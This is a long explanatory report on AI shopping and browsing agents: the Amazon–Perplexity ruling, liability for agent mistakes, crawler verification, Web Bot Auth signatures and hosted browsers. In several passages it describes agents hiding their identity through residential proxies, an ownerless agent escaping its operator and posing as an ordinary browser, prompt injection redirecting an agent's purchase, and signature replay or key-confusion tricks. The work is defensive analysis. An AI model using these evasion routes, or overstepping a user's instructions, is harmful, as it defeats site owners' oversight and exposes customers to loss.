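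The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's petition. It argued that the ruling left it unclear when an operator is responsible for what its agent does, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). This is a good objection, because a company that can choose every click and still leave the legal responsibility with its customer has less reason to be careful.

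The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a joint brief supporting Perplexity. They urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation likewise argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and payment details at checkout.

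On this view, the customer is entitled to use her account, and Amazon is objecting only to the software she uses to do it. If a website's objection could turn her choice of software into hacking, it might do the same to her use of an ad blocker, or a blind customer's use of a program that reads pages aloud. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. Perplexity said in its response to the lawsuit that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

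The argument for letting customers choose their own tools seems stronger when the alternative is applying a criminal statute. It is weaker as a defence of Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant, because a customer can choose a tool without hiding it from the shop. But Amazon had already made clear that it would block the Assistant if it could identify it, so a duty to identify agents would in practice have let Amazon veto them.

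Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's analysis on his blog, sees no easy answer. He points out that website operators need the power to keep out hostile visitors, but will also claim more of that power than they should have.

### What a website can still do

The ruling does not oblige Amazon to let Comet in. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse ten days after losing its bid for a rehearing, and did not need a court's permission. But a technical block has no effect on agents that the website fails to recognise. The usual way to turn away software by name is robots.txt, a file that lists programs and the pages they should not fetch. Amazon's file lists 99 agents that should stay out of the whole site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Meta has not published a name for Muse that Amazon could add. Even listed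 software can ignore the file, because it is only a request.

A website can also forbid agents in its terms of service. The appeals judges said in a footnote that their ruling did not impair Amazon's ability to do this. But the terms bind the customer who accepted them, not the company that made the agent. When Amazon blocked Muse, all of its stated complaints were about Meta, but it cited its Conditions of Use, a contract to which Meta is not a party. Amazon could close a customer's account or perhaps sue her, but it has little reason to do either to someone who is trying to buy something.

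Contract claims are more useful against a company that has itself accepted the terms. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which copied data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking claim in 2022. The trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

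A website could still bring several other claims against an agent's maker. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here the website's servers), the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works, and tortious interference, which can cover persuading someone to break a contract. Tortious interference seems particularly suitable because it could connect the customer's breach of the shop's terms with the company whose product caused it.

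There is some precedent for suing the software's maker. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied software for buying up scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, RMG's customers ran the software themselves, though RMG helped by relaying their requests through many internet addresses.

### When the bank treats the agent's mistakes as the customer's

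Some banks are using their terms to decide who pays for an agent's mistakes. Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 and Chase's from 1 January 2027 treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer. Since Chase also blocks outside agents, this rule would matter there mostly for agents that get past the block.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a $120 electricity bill, and it pays $1,200. Under terms like these, the customer has still authorised the whole amount. The bank therefore doesn't have to find out what the customer told the agent, which it often can't check.

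The terms may not always be enforceable, because customers can't sign away their rights under the 1978 statute on debit cards and bank transfers. If the extra $1,080 is unauthorised under that statute, which is still uncertain, the bank can't change that by contract. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't help the banks much either, because it treats the user as the one who enters the website but doesn't settle whether she authorised everything that happened there.

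An agent in the account might also belong to someone other than the customer. If a thief's agent logs in with her password, she hasn't authorised it, but the bank's records could look much the same as if she had. She might then have to convince the bank that she had no agent.

### If the browser runs on the operator's servers

No court has decided this case or the next one, so the answers here are analysis and not settled law.

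Muse and Dots normally browse from their operators' clouds, so the operators' own machines connect to the shop's servers. Perplexity won largely because its machines made no such connection. Cooley thinks that a direct connection, or greater control over the agent, might support a finding that the company itself accessed the website.

The operator could reply that the customer still gives the orders and only rents the computer that carries them out. A copyright case about Cablevision's remote video recorder offers some support. Cablevision ran the recorder as a service, but the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. An agent's customer does less than that, since she might only ask for shoes, and the operator's model then selects which buttons to press.

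If a court did find that Meta had accessed Amazon's servers, it would have to consider whether the customer's permission is enough, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided. *Power Ventures* suggests that permission is not enough once the website has clearly refused access, and Amazon has asked Meta to remove the store from Muse and blocked the agent. Meta therefore seems more exposed to a hacking claim than Perplexity was, though Amazon would still have to prove the rest of its case.

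The ruling may encourage the kind of undeclared traffic that websites find hardest to identify. Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. It is legally safer to run the agent on the customer's computer. But a website may find such an agent harder to recognise, because its requests come from the customer's usual device and internet address. An agent in the operator's cloud is easier to label, and OpenAI already signs its cloud browser's requests.

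An ownerless agent might stand out from that traffic. If it ran on a rented server, its requests would come from a data centre unless it routed them through a household connection.

### If there is no user

Suppose an operator loses control of an agent, and the agent opens an account at a shop by itself. The Ninth Circuit attributed Comet's access to the user, but this agent has no user. Under the court's reasoning, the agent is a tool, so it can't be the "whoever" in the Act either. If the Act is read literally, there may be no offender.

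A court would probably look for the person behind the agent. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had expected. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction under the same Act, holding that the Act required him to have intended the unauthorised access but not the damage that followed. Someone who deliberately released an agent to break into accounts would be in a similar position, but an operator whose agent escaped by accident would not, because they never intended the access. A negligence claim might fit that case better, if the claimant could identify the operator.

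The law firm Shumaker points out that many statutes depend on what a person knows or intends, so courts may have to decide whose intent counts when an agent acts, even if the agent has a user. If a customer asks an agent for shoes and it starts reading other people's orders, it is hard to say that the customer intended that access.

The website can still lawfully shut out an ownerless agent, and it has no customer to upset. But it can't bring a legal claim without somebody to sue. Its terms of service don't help, because nobody is bound when software clicks "I agree" without acting for anyone. To keep the agent out, the website has to recognise it or ask for something it can't provide.

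## How do websites verify search crawlers, and does the method work for agents?

Websites verify a search crawler by checking that its request comes from a network address that the crawler's operator controls. This method has worked well for software that reads public pages. For a delegated agent, it can confirm at most whose servers the agent runs on, not which customer sent it or what that customer allowed. It doesn't work at all for an agent running on the customer's own computer.

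### Why a name proves nothing

A crawler gives its name in the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers also send. Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search index, writes "Googlebot" there. Any other program can write the same word, because the sender composes the string and nothing in it can be checked. According to eSecurity Planet's *Spoofing Googlebot*, a Google spokesperson conceded that anyone can set a browser to claim any user agent.

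Most websites want to appear in Google's results, so many of them let Googlebot read pages that they close to other bots. This gives other bots a reason to pose as Googlebot. Site owners who tried to block impostors by IP address risked blocking the real crawler too and dropping out of Google's results. Search Engine Watch (2006) reported that some of these owners wished for "certified" crawlers at a conference in San Jose that year.

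In *How to verify Googlebot*, Google (2006) recommended that site owners verify its crawler using the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Google declined to publish a list of the crawler's addresses because they change. Its crawling team had moved Googlebot to new addresses some years earlier and had struggled to alert site owners who had written the old ones into their software.

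### Looking up an address in both directions

Suppose a visitor calls itself Googlebot and its request comes from the address 66.249.66.1. Google's current instructions have the website do four things:

1. Look up the name that belongs to the address, which engineers call a reverse lookup. DNS returns crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
2. Check that this name falls under one of Google's domains. It does, because it ends in googlebot.com.
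3. Look up the address that belongs to the name, a forward lookup. DNS returns 66.249.66.1.
4. Compare this with the visitor's address. The two match, so the request came from Google.

Without the forward lookup, the check would be easy to cheat. Whoever controls an address also controls the name that a reverse lookup returns for it, so an impostor at 203.0.113.5 could set that name to crawl-203-0-113-5.googlebot.com and pass the first two steps. The impostor would fail the third step because only Google, which owns googlebot.com, decides which addresses the names under that domain lead to, and it would not point one of them at the impostor's machine.

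The impostor also cannot succeed by putting Google's address on its request. The website would send its replies to that address, so they would go to Google, and the impostor could not complete the connection.

Other search engines soon copied the check. In *MSFT adds bot verification*, Cutts reported that Microsoft had set up its DNS records the same way a couple of months after Google, and that Ask had followed. Bing (2012) gave site owners the same two lookups for verifying its crawler, Bingbot.

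### From address lists to verified bots

Bing also warned site owners in 2012 not to rely on fixed lists of IP addresses, because a site with an outdated list might block new Bingbot machines by mistake. Bing did not publish a list then, but Microsoft published Bingbot's addresses in November 2021, shortly after Google had done the same for its crawler, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *BingBot's IP Addresses In JSON File Officially From Microsoft Bing* (2021).

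Both companies now keep their lists in files that software can read, so a website can download a fresh copy regularly. Google suggests the DNS lookups for occasional checks and the lists for checking visitors in bulk. Comparing an address with a stored list is quicker because the lookups require two DNS queries. As Google saw in 2006, though, a stored list can still become outdated between downloads.

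A list also has to be narrow, because Microsoft and Google both rent out computers, and an address that belongs to one of them may be running a stranger's program. iamlost (2019), a poster on the WebmasterWorld forum, calls it meaningless "in these cloud days" that a self-described Bingbot comes from a Microsoft address, and quotes Microsoft's instruction that the address must resolve to a name ending in search.msn.com. Google keeps separate lists for its ordinary crawlers, its special-purpose crawlers and the programs that fetch pages at a user's request. Some addresses in the last group resolve to names under googleusercontent.com. Google says these may carry requests from users of other companies' websites that run on its cloud, so a match on that domain proves much less than a match on googlebot.com.

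Few website owners want to maintain such lists for dozens of crawlers. Companies that filter web traffic do it for them, and a "verified bot" is essentially a crawler that has passed this kind of check. According to Akamai, the check uses the name the bot declares and, for most bots, a predictable set of addresses or networks. Akamai recommends using at least two factors to keep impersonators out, and admits that the work "has always been a game of guesswork" that needs a lot of maintenance. Cloudflare publishes its list of verified bots. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which tested Cloudflare's blocking settings from outside, infers that one setting probably also blocks visitors that use a verified bot's name but come from an undocumented address.

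### How common are fake crawlers?

The estimates run from under 1% to almost 90%, largely because they come from very different websites.

Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake* reports rates of impersonation at the high end. The founder of a new, unadvertised website compared two weeks of server logs with the addresses that crawler and assistant operators publish. Of 799 requests in Googlebot's name, 692 came from unlisted addresses, as did 27 of the 33 requests in the names of AI assistants that fetch pages for users. Some of those 27 were attempts to find files where careless site owners keep passwords, which a person wouldn't ask ChatGPT to read.

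Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found far fewer fakes on 36 websites at their university in February and March 2025. Their logs held only scrambled addresses, to protect visitors' privacy, so the researchers could not compare them directly with the operators' published lists. Instead, they looked for bots that sent more than 90% of their requests from one network, and treated requests from other networks as possible fakes. By this measure, 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits were suspect (about 0.4%), as were 381 of 15,132 visits by the crawler of Baidu, a Chinese search engine (2.5%). The university had already filtered out some impostors, so the true share was probably higher. But the method can also flag genuine crawlers, as one of the "suspicious" networks for AhrefsBot, a marketing company's crawler, carries Ahrefs' own name.

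An older count by the security company Incapsula found one fake for every 24 visits by Googlebot, according to Search Engine Watch's *Fake Googlebot Activity up 61%*. Two companies that sell bot protection give similar figures for AI crawlers. Over two weeks, 5.7% of the traffic using the names of 16 AI crawlers and scrapers was fake, according to HUMAN Security. DataDome found the highest rate for Perplexity's crawler, at nearly 2.4%.

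These percentages depend heavily on how many genuine visits a site gets. Impostors scan obscure sites as well as famous ones, but Google had visited the new website only 107 times. If a site with 100,000 genuine visits had received the same 692 fake ones, they would have made up 0.7% of the total. The 87% figure is a poor guide to the web as a whole, though the fake visits show that even an unknown site attracts impostors within days.

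### Why control of a network was enough

The check proves that a request came from an address that Google controls and uses for its crawlers, but not that the request is harmless. Website owners could accept this limit because of what a search crawler is.

Google alone runs Googlebot and decides what it does, so a website can ask Google to slow it down if it visits too often. Googlebot's purpose hardly changes from year to year, and Google promises that its common crawlers always obey robots.txt when crawling automatically. Googlebot reads public pages without logging in, so letting a crawler in by mistake exposes little that an ordinary visitor could not see. Google also wants websites to recognise Googlebot, because it needs to read their pages to provide search results.

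Delegated agents strain every one of these conditions.

In March 2026, Google documented the name Google-Agent and a separate list of IP addresses for it, according to its changelog. Google says the name covers agents that run on its servers and carry out tasks for users. A website can use the list to confirm that a visitor is one of these agents, but it can't tell from the address which user sent the agent, because every user's agent has the same name and draws on the same addresses. If one user tells an agent to try stolen passwords, the website can complain to Google or block the address, which may also shut out other users.

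The same agent may compare prices in the morning and cancel a hotel booking in the afternoon. Google's user-triggered programs, including Google-Agent, generally ignore robots.txt on the grounds that a person asked for the page. That is a fair reason, since robots.txt was meant for crawlers, but it leaves the website without the usual way to tell a recognised bot where it may go. The website has to judge each action instead, and it can't use the IP address to distinguish them because all of them come from the same one.

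Suppose two agents log in to a bank from Google's addresses with the right passwords. One works for the account holder and the other for a thief who bought the password. Both correctly pass the DNS check because both run on Google's servers. But the bank needs to know whether the account holder sent the agent, and the DNS check can't establish this. The question didn't arise for crawlers that only read public pages.

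Many agents run on rented servers, and some operators deliberately spread their traffic across networks. In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents to websites they had built for testing (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always arrived from one network, which belonged to Cloudflare. The cloud versions of two other agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, arrived from 35 and 34 different networks, and an address-checking service classed almost none of their addresses as data centres. Both use residential proxies, which relay requests through household internet connections. An operator can't set the DNS names for other people's home connections, and a website that put those addresses on an allowlist would also admit anyone else who used them. Even when the addresses are stable, several companies' agents may share them through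 a browser provider.

**Home computers.** Agents that run on the customer's machine use the customer's internet connection. In the same experiment, they came from the same network as the researchers' ordinary browsing. A reverse lookup on such an address typically leads to an internet provider rather than the agent's developer, so even an agent that identifies itself truthfully would fail the check. It may not need to pass, though, because websites already treat home and office addresses leniently. Fayolle and colleagues found that one of Cloudflare's free bot defences let through simple scripts that openly identified themselves as automation, and suspected this was because their university's addresses had a good reputation.

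Search engines published their crawlers' IP addresses because websites mostly welcomed them. An agent's operator has less reason to do this if it expects websites to block the agent once they recognise it, as Amazon's treatment of Muse suggests they may. A published list is also reliable only if the operator keeps to it. On Search Engine Journal's new website, 24 of 36 requests in the name of Perplexity's crawler came from addresses that were not on Perplexity's list. The founder could not tell how many were fakes, because others had caught Perplexity using unlisted addresses.

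### What a website can still use

Checking IP addresses is still useful for agents that identify themselves and run on their operator's own servers. A shop that wants to admit Google-Agent can accept the name only from Google's listed addresses, so a program running elsewhere gains nothing by using it. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* calls checks on user agents and addresses the "de facto standard". Google has begun to sign some of its agents' requests under Web Bot Auth, but it does not yet sign them all, so for now it tells websites to fall back on checking addresses.

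A bank could make the method slightly more useful by combining it with the login. It could ask customers which agent they use, then refuse any login by a declared agent from another operator's addresses. A thief with a stolen password would have to use the same company's agent as the victim, or log in without declaring an agent. This would make theft somewhat harder, but the bank would still need another way to learn what the customer had authorised.

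The check can't verify a considerable amount of traffic. Fingerprint's *Bot directory* labels the bots it can detect as "Verified", "Signed" or "Unknown". Search crawlers such as Bingbot are mostly verified, as is the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's Dots are signed. But coding agents that can run on a customer's own computer, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are listed as unknown, although well-known companies make them and millions of requests from such tools may be legitimate.

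An ownerless agent on a rented server could pass a DNS check if it registered a domain and its hosting company let it choose the server's name, because it could then make the reverse and forward lookups agree. Passing would prove only that the agent controlled both the domain and the server, and website operators have no reason to trust a domain they have never heard of. Googlebot's check is useful because operators already know that Google owns googlebot.com.

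An ownerless agent on its own server can't use an exception that a website limits to Google's addresses. This counts against the third premise, that such an agent can pass the relaxed test, at least where websites limit the exception by address. But instead of calling itself Google-Agent, the agent can use an ordinary browser's name and a household proxy, and the website will then have no operator's list to check it against.

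## What does a signed request prove about the agent that sent it?

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular secret key signed the request. This is better evidence of who operates the agent than an IP address, because the signature works from any network and a stranger on the same rented servers can't produce it. But it doesn't identify the customer or show what the customer allowed, and it doesn't help against agents that don't sign.

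### How an agent signs

A public-key signature uses a pair of linked keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the message has changed or someone signed it with a different private key.

Web Bot Auth applies this method to web requests. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and the current draft is by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. It works in four steps:

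1. The operator generates a key pair and keeps the private key on its own servers.
2. It publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed place on its website. OpenAI keeps its directory on chatgpt.com, according to Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a guide from a company that sells bot detection.
3. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs chosen parts of the request and attaches the signature in extra headers.
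4. The website reads the directory's address from the request, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later visits.

The website has to be careful in the last step, because a stranger chose the address it contacts. Meunier and Major advise websites to limit the file's size and how long they wait for it, and to refuse addresses inside their own network.

### One request, field by field

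Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for operators, gives an example of the headers on a signed request. Seven fields matter, and each limits a different kind of misuse:

- **Authority** is the website that the request is for, such as example.com. A dishonest website that receives a signed request can't forward it to a bank and pose as the agent, because the bank's name won't match.
- **Created** is the time of signing, in the example midnight (UTC) on 1 January 2025. A website can use it to refuse old signatures, even if the operator set a distant expiry date.
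- **Expires** is the time after which the signature is no longer valid, here one hour later. It limits how long a stolen copy is useful. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare advises that a minute is often enough.
- **Keyid** tells the website which of the operator's keys to use. The operator calculates it from the key itself, so the website can detect a key with the wrong label.
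- **Nonce** is a random value for one use only. A website that remembers it can refuse a second request with the same signature.
- **Tag** is always "web-bot-auth". It stops someone from passing off a signature made for another purpose as an agent's identification.
- **Signature-Agent** is the address of the key directory. The signature covers this field, so nobody can change it on the way and credit the request to a different operator.

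The website also has to look up stored keys by keyid and directory address together, as Meunier and Major require. Suppose an attacker visits a shop under its own name, and the shop stores the attacker's public key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives chatgpt.com as the directory. If the shop searches its stored keys by keyid alone, it will find the attacker's key, which matches the signature, and wrongly conclude that OpenAI sent the request. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the shop would never contact its directory.

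Cloudflare's example signs only the authority (the website's hostname), the Signature-Agent field and the values that describe the signature. The signature doesn't cover the page, the action or the contents of an order. Until it expires, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same website, so a signature copied from a visit to a shoe page could be attached to an order for forty pairs. Encryption hides the request from most eavesdroppers, but companies that relay the website's traffic can see it. Someone who copied the signature would still need the customer's login to use the customer's account.

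An operator can prevent this by signing more of the request, including the page's address, the type of action and a digest of the contents (a short code that changes if the contents do). Meunier and Major leave these optional. They point out that most automated traffic only reads pages, and that a compulsory digest would force every agent to calculate one before sending the contents. This makes sense for crawlers, but an agent that places orders ought to sign the order.

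The nonce is the least dependable of the seven fields, because it works only if the website records the nonces it has received and shares that record among all its servers. In a June 2026 version of their draft, Meunier and Major recommended that agents include a nonce of 64 random bytes. They had dropped this advice by September and now refer readers to the general standard for signing web requests. A website can still require a nonce, but Cloudflare doesn't list it as a required field.

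### What the signature leaves open

Meunier and Major claim only that somebody who holds a key published at that address signed those parts of the message. The request might be a copy, so the website doesn't know that the key's holder sent it. If the website requires a fresh nonce and the signature covers the whole request, the website can be fairly confident that the key's holder sent it.

A signed request lets a website recognise the same operator from one visit to the next, limit how many requests that operator makes, and complain to somebody when an agent misbehaves. The operator can also move to new servers or replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the website recognises the operator by its directory's address.

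The signature usually belongs to the company that runs the agent or its browser, and many customers' agents can share it, so it may not identify the user. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a key, because websites could use the keys to track people. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the company is experimenting with forwarding information about the end user to websites, so that the sites can apply their rules to the person ultimately responsible.

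A signed request does not prove that the customer permitted it. If a customer tells an agent to spend up to $80 on shoes and it spends $800, the signature is still valid, because the basic signature contains no record of what the customer agreed to. Payment companies are extending these signatures to cover purchases.

A signature doesn't show that the agent is still following its user's instructions. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into changing the delivery address, the operator's software will sign that request like any other, and the website will receive a valid signature.

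A thief who steals the private key can sign as the operator from anywhere. The operator's only remedy is to remove the public key from its directory, but websites may keep accepting the thief's signatures until their stored copies of the key expire, which can take up to a day in Cloudflare's example. Meunier and Major acknowledge that the protocol gives the operator no way to warn websites sooner.

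The risk of theft also makes signing harder for agents that run on customers' own computers. If an operator put its private key on a million home computers, somebody would probably copy it. The operator's servers could sign each request instead, but that would take extra work and add a delay. This may be one reason OpenAI's Dots visit websites without a signature when they switch from the cloud browser to the customer's computer.

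### Who decides which keys count

Anyone can make a key pair with two commands from Cloudflare's guide, one to create the private key and one to extract the public key. An agent with no owner but with a server and a web domain could then publish a key directory and produce signatures as valid as OpenAI's. Meunier and Major accept this, and also that an agent with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again under another. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

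A signature is therefore only as useful as the website's knowledge of who controls the address. OpenAI's signature is informative because people know that chatgpt.com belongs to OpenAI. Few website owners can investigate hundreds of lesser-known operators, so many rely on a list that someone else maintains.

An operator applies to join Cloudflare's list through a form in the Cloudflare dashboard. It chooses signatures as its verification method and gives the address of its key directory. It must also sign the directory with every key the directory contains, which prevents someone else from copying the file and registering in the operator's name. If Cloudflare rejects the application, the dashboard doesn't show why, but the operator can ask Cloudflare's support staff.

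For this "Verified" status, Cloudflare requires an operator to identify its bot or agent honestly, through a signature, a published list of IP addresses or DNS. The bot must also obey robots.txt, send requests at a reasonable rate, and not attack websites or evade their owners' preferences. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents", a separate category the company introduced in 2025, as agents that end users direct and whose platform signs their requests. Since 1 July 2026, Cloudflare has counted them as Verified too.

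Cloudflare removes services that break the requirements, for example by listing IP addresses they share with other services. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Cloudflare also drops entries whose traffic stops and restores them when it resumes. But removing an entry because of one bad agent could affect thousands of customers covered by the same entry.

Neither requirement verifies the operator's legal identity, so an ownerless agent that signed its requests and behaved well might in principle satisfy both. It would have more trouble looking like a service that many people use. Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, far more than one agent would need to run its own affairs. Agent Community also mentions volume thresholds. A human reviewer might ask who runs the service, but review is becoming automatic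 as applications increase, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic*.

Other companies divide the work differently. Akamai leaves it to each website's owner to admit OpenAI's signed traffic, while Vercel handles it automatically.

### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

OpenAI is the clearest example of a large operator that signs its agents' requests. It signed those from its earlier browsing agent, Operator, and now signs those from the cloud browser that Dots use. Google signs some of its agents' requests but still calls this experimental. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* shows an example header with Shopify's address, but one header is little evidence of how much of Shopify's traffic is signed.

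Meta's Muse is the most important exception, since it doesn't identify itself when it uses its browser. Instinct doesn't either. A website that accepts only signed agents would therefore lose the customers who use Muse, one of the largest new services.

Companies that sit between the agent and the website do much of the checking. Cloudflare, Akamai, Vercel and HUMAN can all recognise OpenAI's signatures. A website can also check them itself, but it then has to fetch, store and refresh the keys. Some of the more precise controls cost money. For example, Cloudflare has a field for writing rules about signed agents that act as intermediaries, but only Enterprise customers with bot management can use it, according to Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.signed_agent*.

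### Has the standards body adopted the drafts?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, took on the drafts on 1 September 2026. Sources disagree about this, partly because the drafts had already circulated for more than a year.

In May 2025, the cover of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) named "Web Bot Auth" as the working group, but the IETF didn't approve that group's charter until 23 October 2025. In December 2025, the group's page still listed Meunier's drafts only as related documents, meaning they were individual proposals. Meunier and Major later merged the two main drafts, on signing and on key directories. The document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) records the merged text's approval as a working group draft on 1 September. Earlier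 reports that the group had not adopted the drafts were correct at the time.

By adopting the draft, the group agreed to work on it, but this does not make it a standard. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it, and the IETF asks people to cite such documents only as work in progress. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group had planned to send its specification to the IETF's steering group by April 2026, but it did not adopt a first version until five months after that.

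Because the drafts are unfinished, an operator that follows the adopted September draft may fail Cloudflare's check, even though one of the draft's authors works there. The draft requires operators to send Signature-Agent in a newer format introduced in later drafts, though it lets websites accept the old one too. According to Cloudflare's guide as of June 2026, its check fails if Signature-Agent uses the newer format. Cloudflare may have updated its system since then.

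### Are a few network companies becoming gatekeepers?

Agent Community calls Cloudflare's programme "centralized and curated". It accepts the programme as useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but regards it as gatekeeping for the rest of the web. A harsher critic, positiveblue, argues in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping* that an allowlist run by one company is vendor approval, not an internet protocol. For much of the web's history, someone could write a new program and use it on any public website without asking a network company first.

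Defenders can reply that Web Bot Auth doesn't require Cloudflare's approval, because any website can fetch an operator's key and decide for itself. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has also proposed a common format for lists, so that other organisations can publish their own and websites can choose among them. As part of this work, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which an operator states its identity, its purpose, its keys and how many requests to expect. Kirazci works at Amazon, so the proposal isn't Cloudflare's alone. The IETF group's charter also commits it to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

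The reply is right about the protocol, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about how websites use it. A small developer can sign every request correctly and still gain nothing if Cloudflare rejects her application. She could ask each website separately to allow her bot, but the protocol is meant to spare operators that work. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* acknowledges that Verified status "increasingly determines" whether websites on its network can easily allow a bot. The status no longer guarantees entry, since each website now chooses which categories to admit, but lacking it can still be a serious disadvantage.

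She might be worse off with no lists at all, because websites would then probably trust only well-known companies. Competing lists seem better, though a common format won't help much until large websites rely on lists from several publishers. Each publisher must also decide whom to include. In their June draft, Meunier and Major identified control over who gets listed as the main problem with a public list.

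A list that admits anyone who behaves well is fair to small developers, but it may also admit an agent that nobody owns. Checking companies' legal identity would make it harder for such an agent to get in, but it would also give the list's publisher more power and exclude some hobbyists. I don't think a better signature can resolve this conflict, because the dispute is about whom to trust.

### What about agents that don't sign?

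Meunier and Major tell operators that Web Bot Auth is the wrong choice if they don't want their agent to identify itself. They also warn websites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests don't have one. Ordinary browsers don't sign requests, so a shop that refused unsigned requests would lose almost all its customers. The IETF group's work excludes methods for finding bots that don't take part.

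A shop that wants to refuse unsigned agents must first use the old bot test to tell them apart from people. An agent that passes as a person won't be refused for lacking a signature.

Signing can still make the bot test more useful. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop in a day, of which 900 work for customers and 100 are abusive. If none of them sign, only 10% of the unsigned agents are abusive, and blocking every agent the shop detects could turn away up to 900 customers. If 855 of the customers' agents sign with keys the shop accepts, 145 agents remain unsigned, and the 100 abusive ones make up about 69% of them. The shop then has a much better case for blocking unsigned agents. In effect, it can treat automation as suspicious again and exempt the agents it knows.

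The improvement depends on nearly all legitimate agents signing. If only half of the 900 sign, 82% of the unsigned agents still work for real customers. Signing currently helps operators at a shop that welcomes agents, but at a bank that bans them it mostly makes the ban easier to enforce. OpenAI's advice to switch to the customer's own computer after a block further weakens the incentive to sign.

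A website can avoid the detection problem by building a separate entrance for agents and requiring an accepted signature there. People don't need that entrance, so the website can refuse every unsigned request there without turning any of them away. An ownerless agent would then have to steal an accepted key, get its own key accepted, or rent a browser from a company that signs for its customers. But if the website's ordinary entrance stays open to anything that looks like a person, the agent can use that entrance without a signature.

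## What happens when legitimate and rogue agents use the same hosted browsers?

A website can struggle to tell a rogue agent in a hosted browser from the browser provider's legitimate customers, because their requests may all carry the same signature. If the website blocks that signature, it blocks all of them. The provider can tell which account or wallet paid for a session and cut off only that customer. But providers may know little about their customers' identities, and at least two sell browsing to anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet.

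### How a hosted browser works

A hosted browser is a normal web browser that runs on a provider's servers while a customer's software controls it over the internet. Browserbase and Anchor Browser specialise in renting them out. Cloudflare offers one called Browser Rendering, and Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, offers AgentCore Browser. A session usually goes like this:

1. The customer's program asks the provider for a session and sends an API key, a secret code that tells the provider whose account to charge.
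2. The provider starts a browser on its servers and gives the program a connection to it.
3. The agent decides what to do next, and the program passes the command to the browser.
4. The browser contacts the website, which receives a network address, a browser fingerprint and perhaps a signature.

Everything in the last step comes from the provider. The API key would identify the customer, but it never reaches the website.

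A customer can also keep an agent logged in between sessions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) describes a feature that saves a browser's cookies after one login and loads them into later sessions. This cuts setup time from minutes to tens of seconds for businesses that run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day. But an agent that goes rogue may already be logged in to the account, in which case the website's login check can't stop it.

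### Whose signature does the website see?

AWS announced a preview of request signing for its browser on 30 October 2025, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)*. Cloudflare's browser was already signing requests by then, and Cloudflare had named Browserbase and Anchor Browser among its first signed agents on 28 August. Raman, Anchor Browser's chief executive, dates the AWS announcement to 30 June in *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work*, but AWS is the better authority on its own product.

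The providers differ in which sessions they sign and whose key they use. The table includes Kernel, a smaller provider that lets customers sign their own sessions.

| Hosted browser | Sessions that carry a signature | Whose key | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Browser | All | Anchor's | Raman |
| Browserbase | Those of customers who request beta access | Browserbase's | Browserbase's *Agent Auth & Identity* and Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase Verified* |
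| AgentCore Browser | Those for which the customer turns signing on | AWS's during the preview | AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* |
| Browser Rendering | All | Cloudflare's | Cloudflare |
| Kernel | Those for which the customer sets up signing | The customer's, in at least one case | Kernel and Cloudflare |

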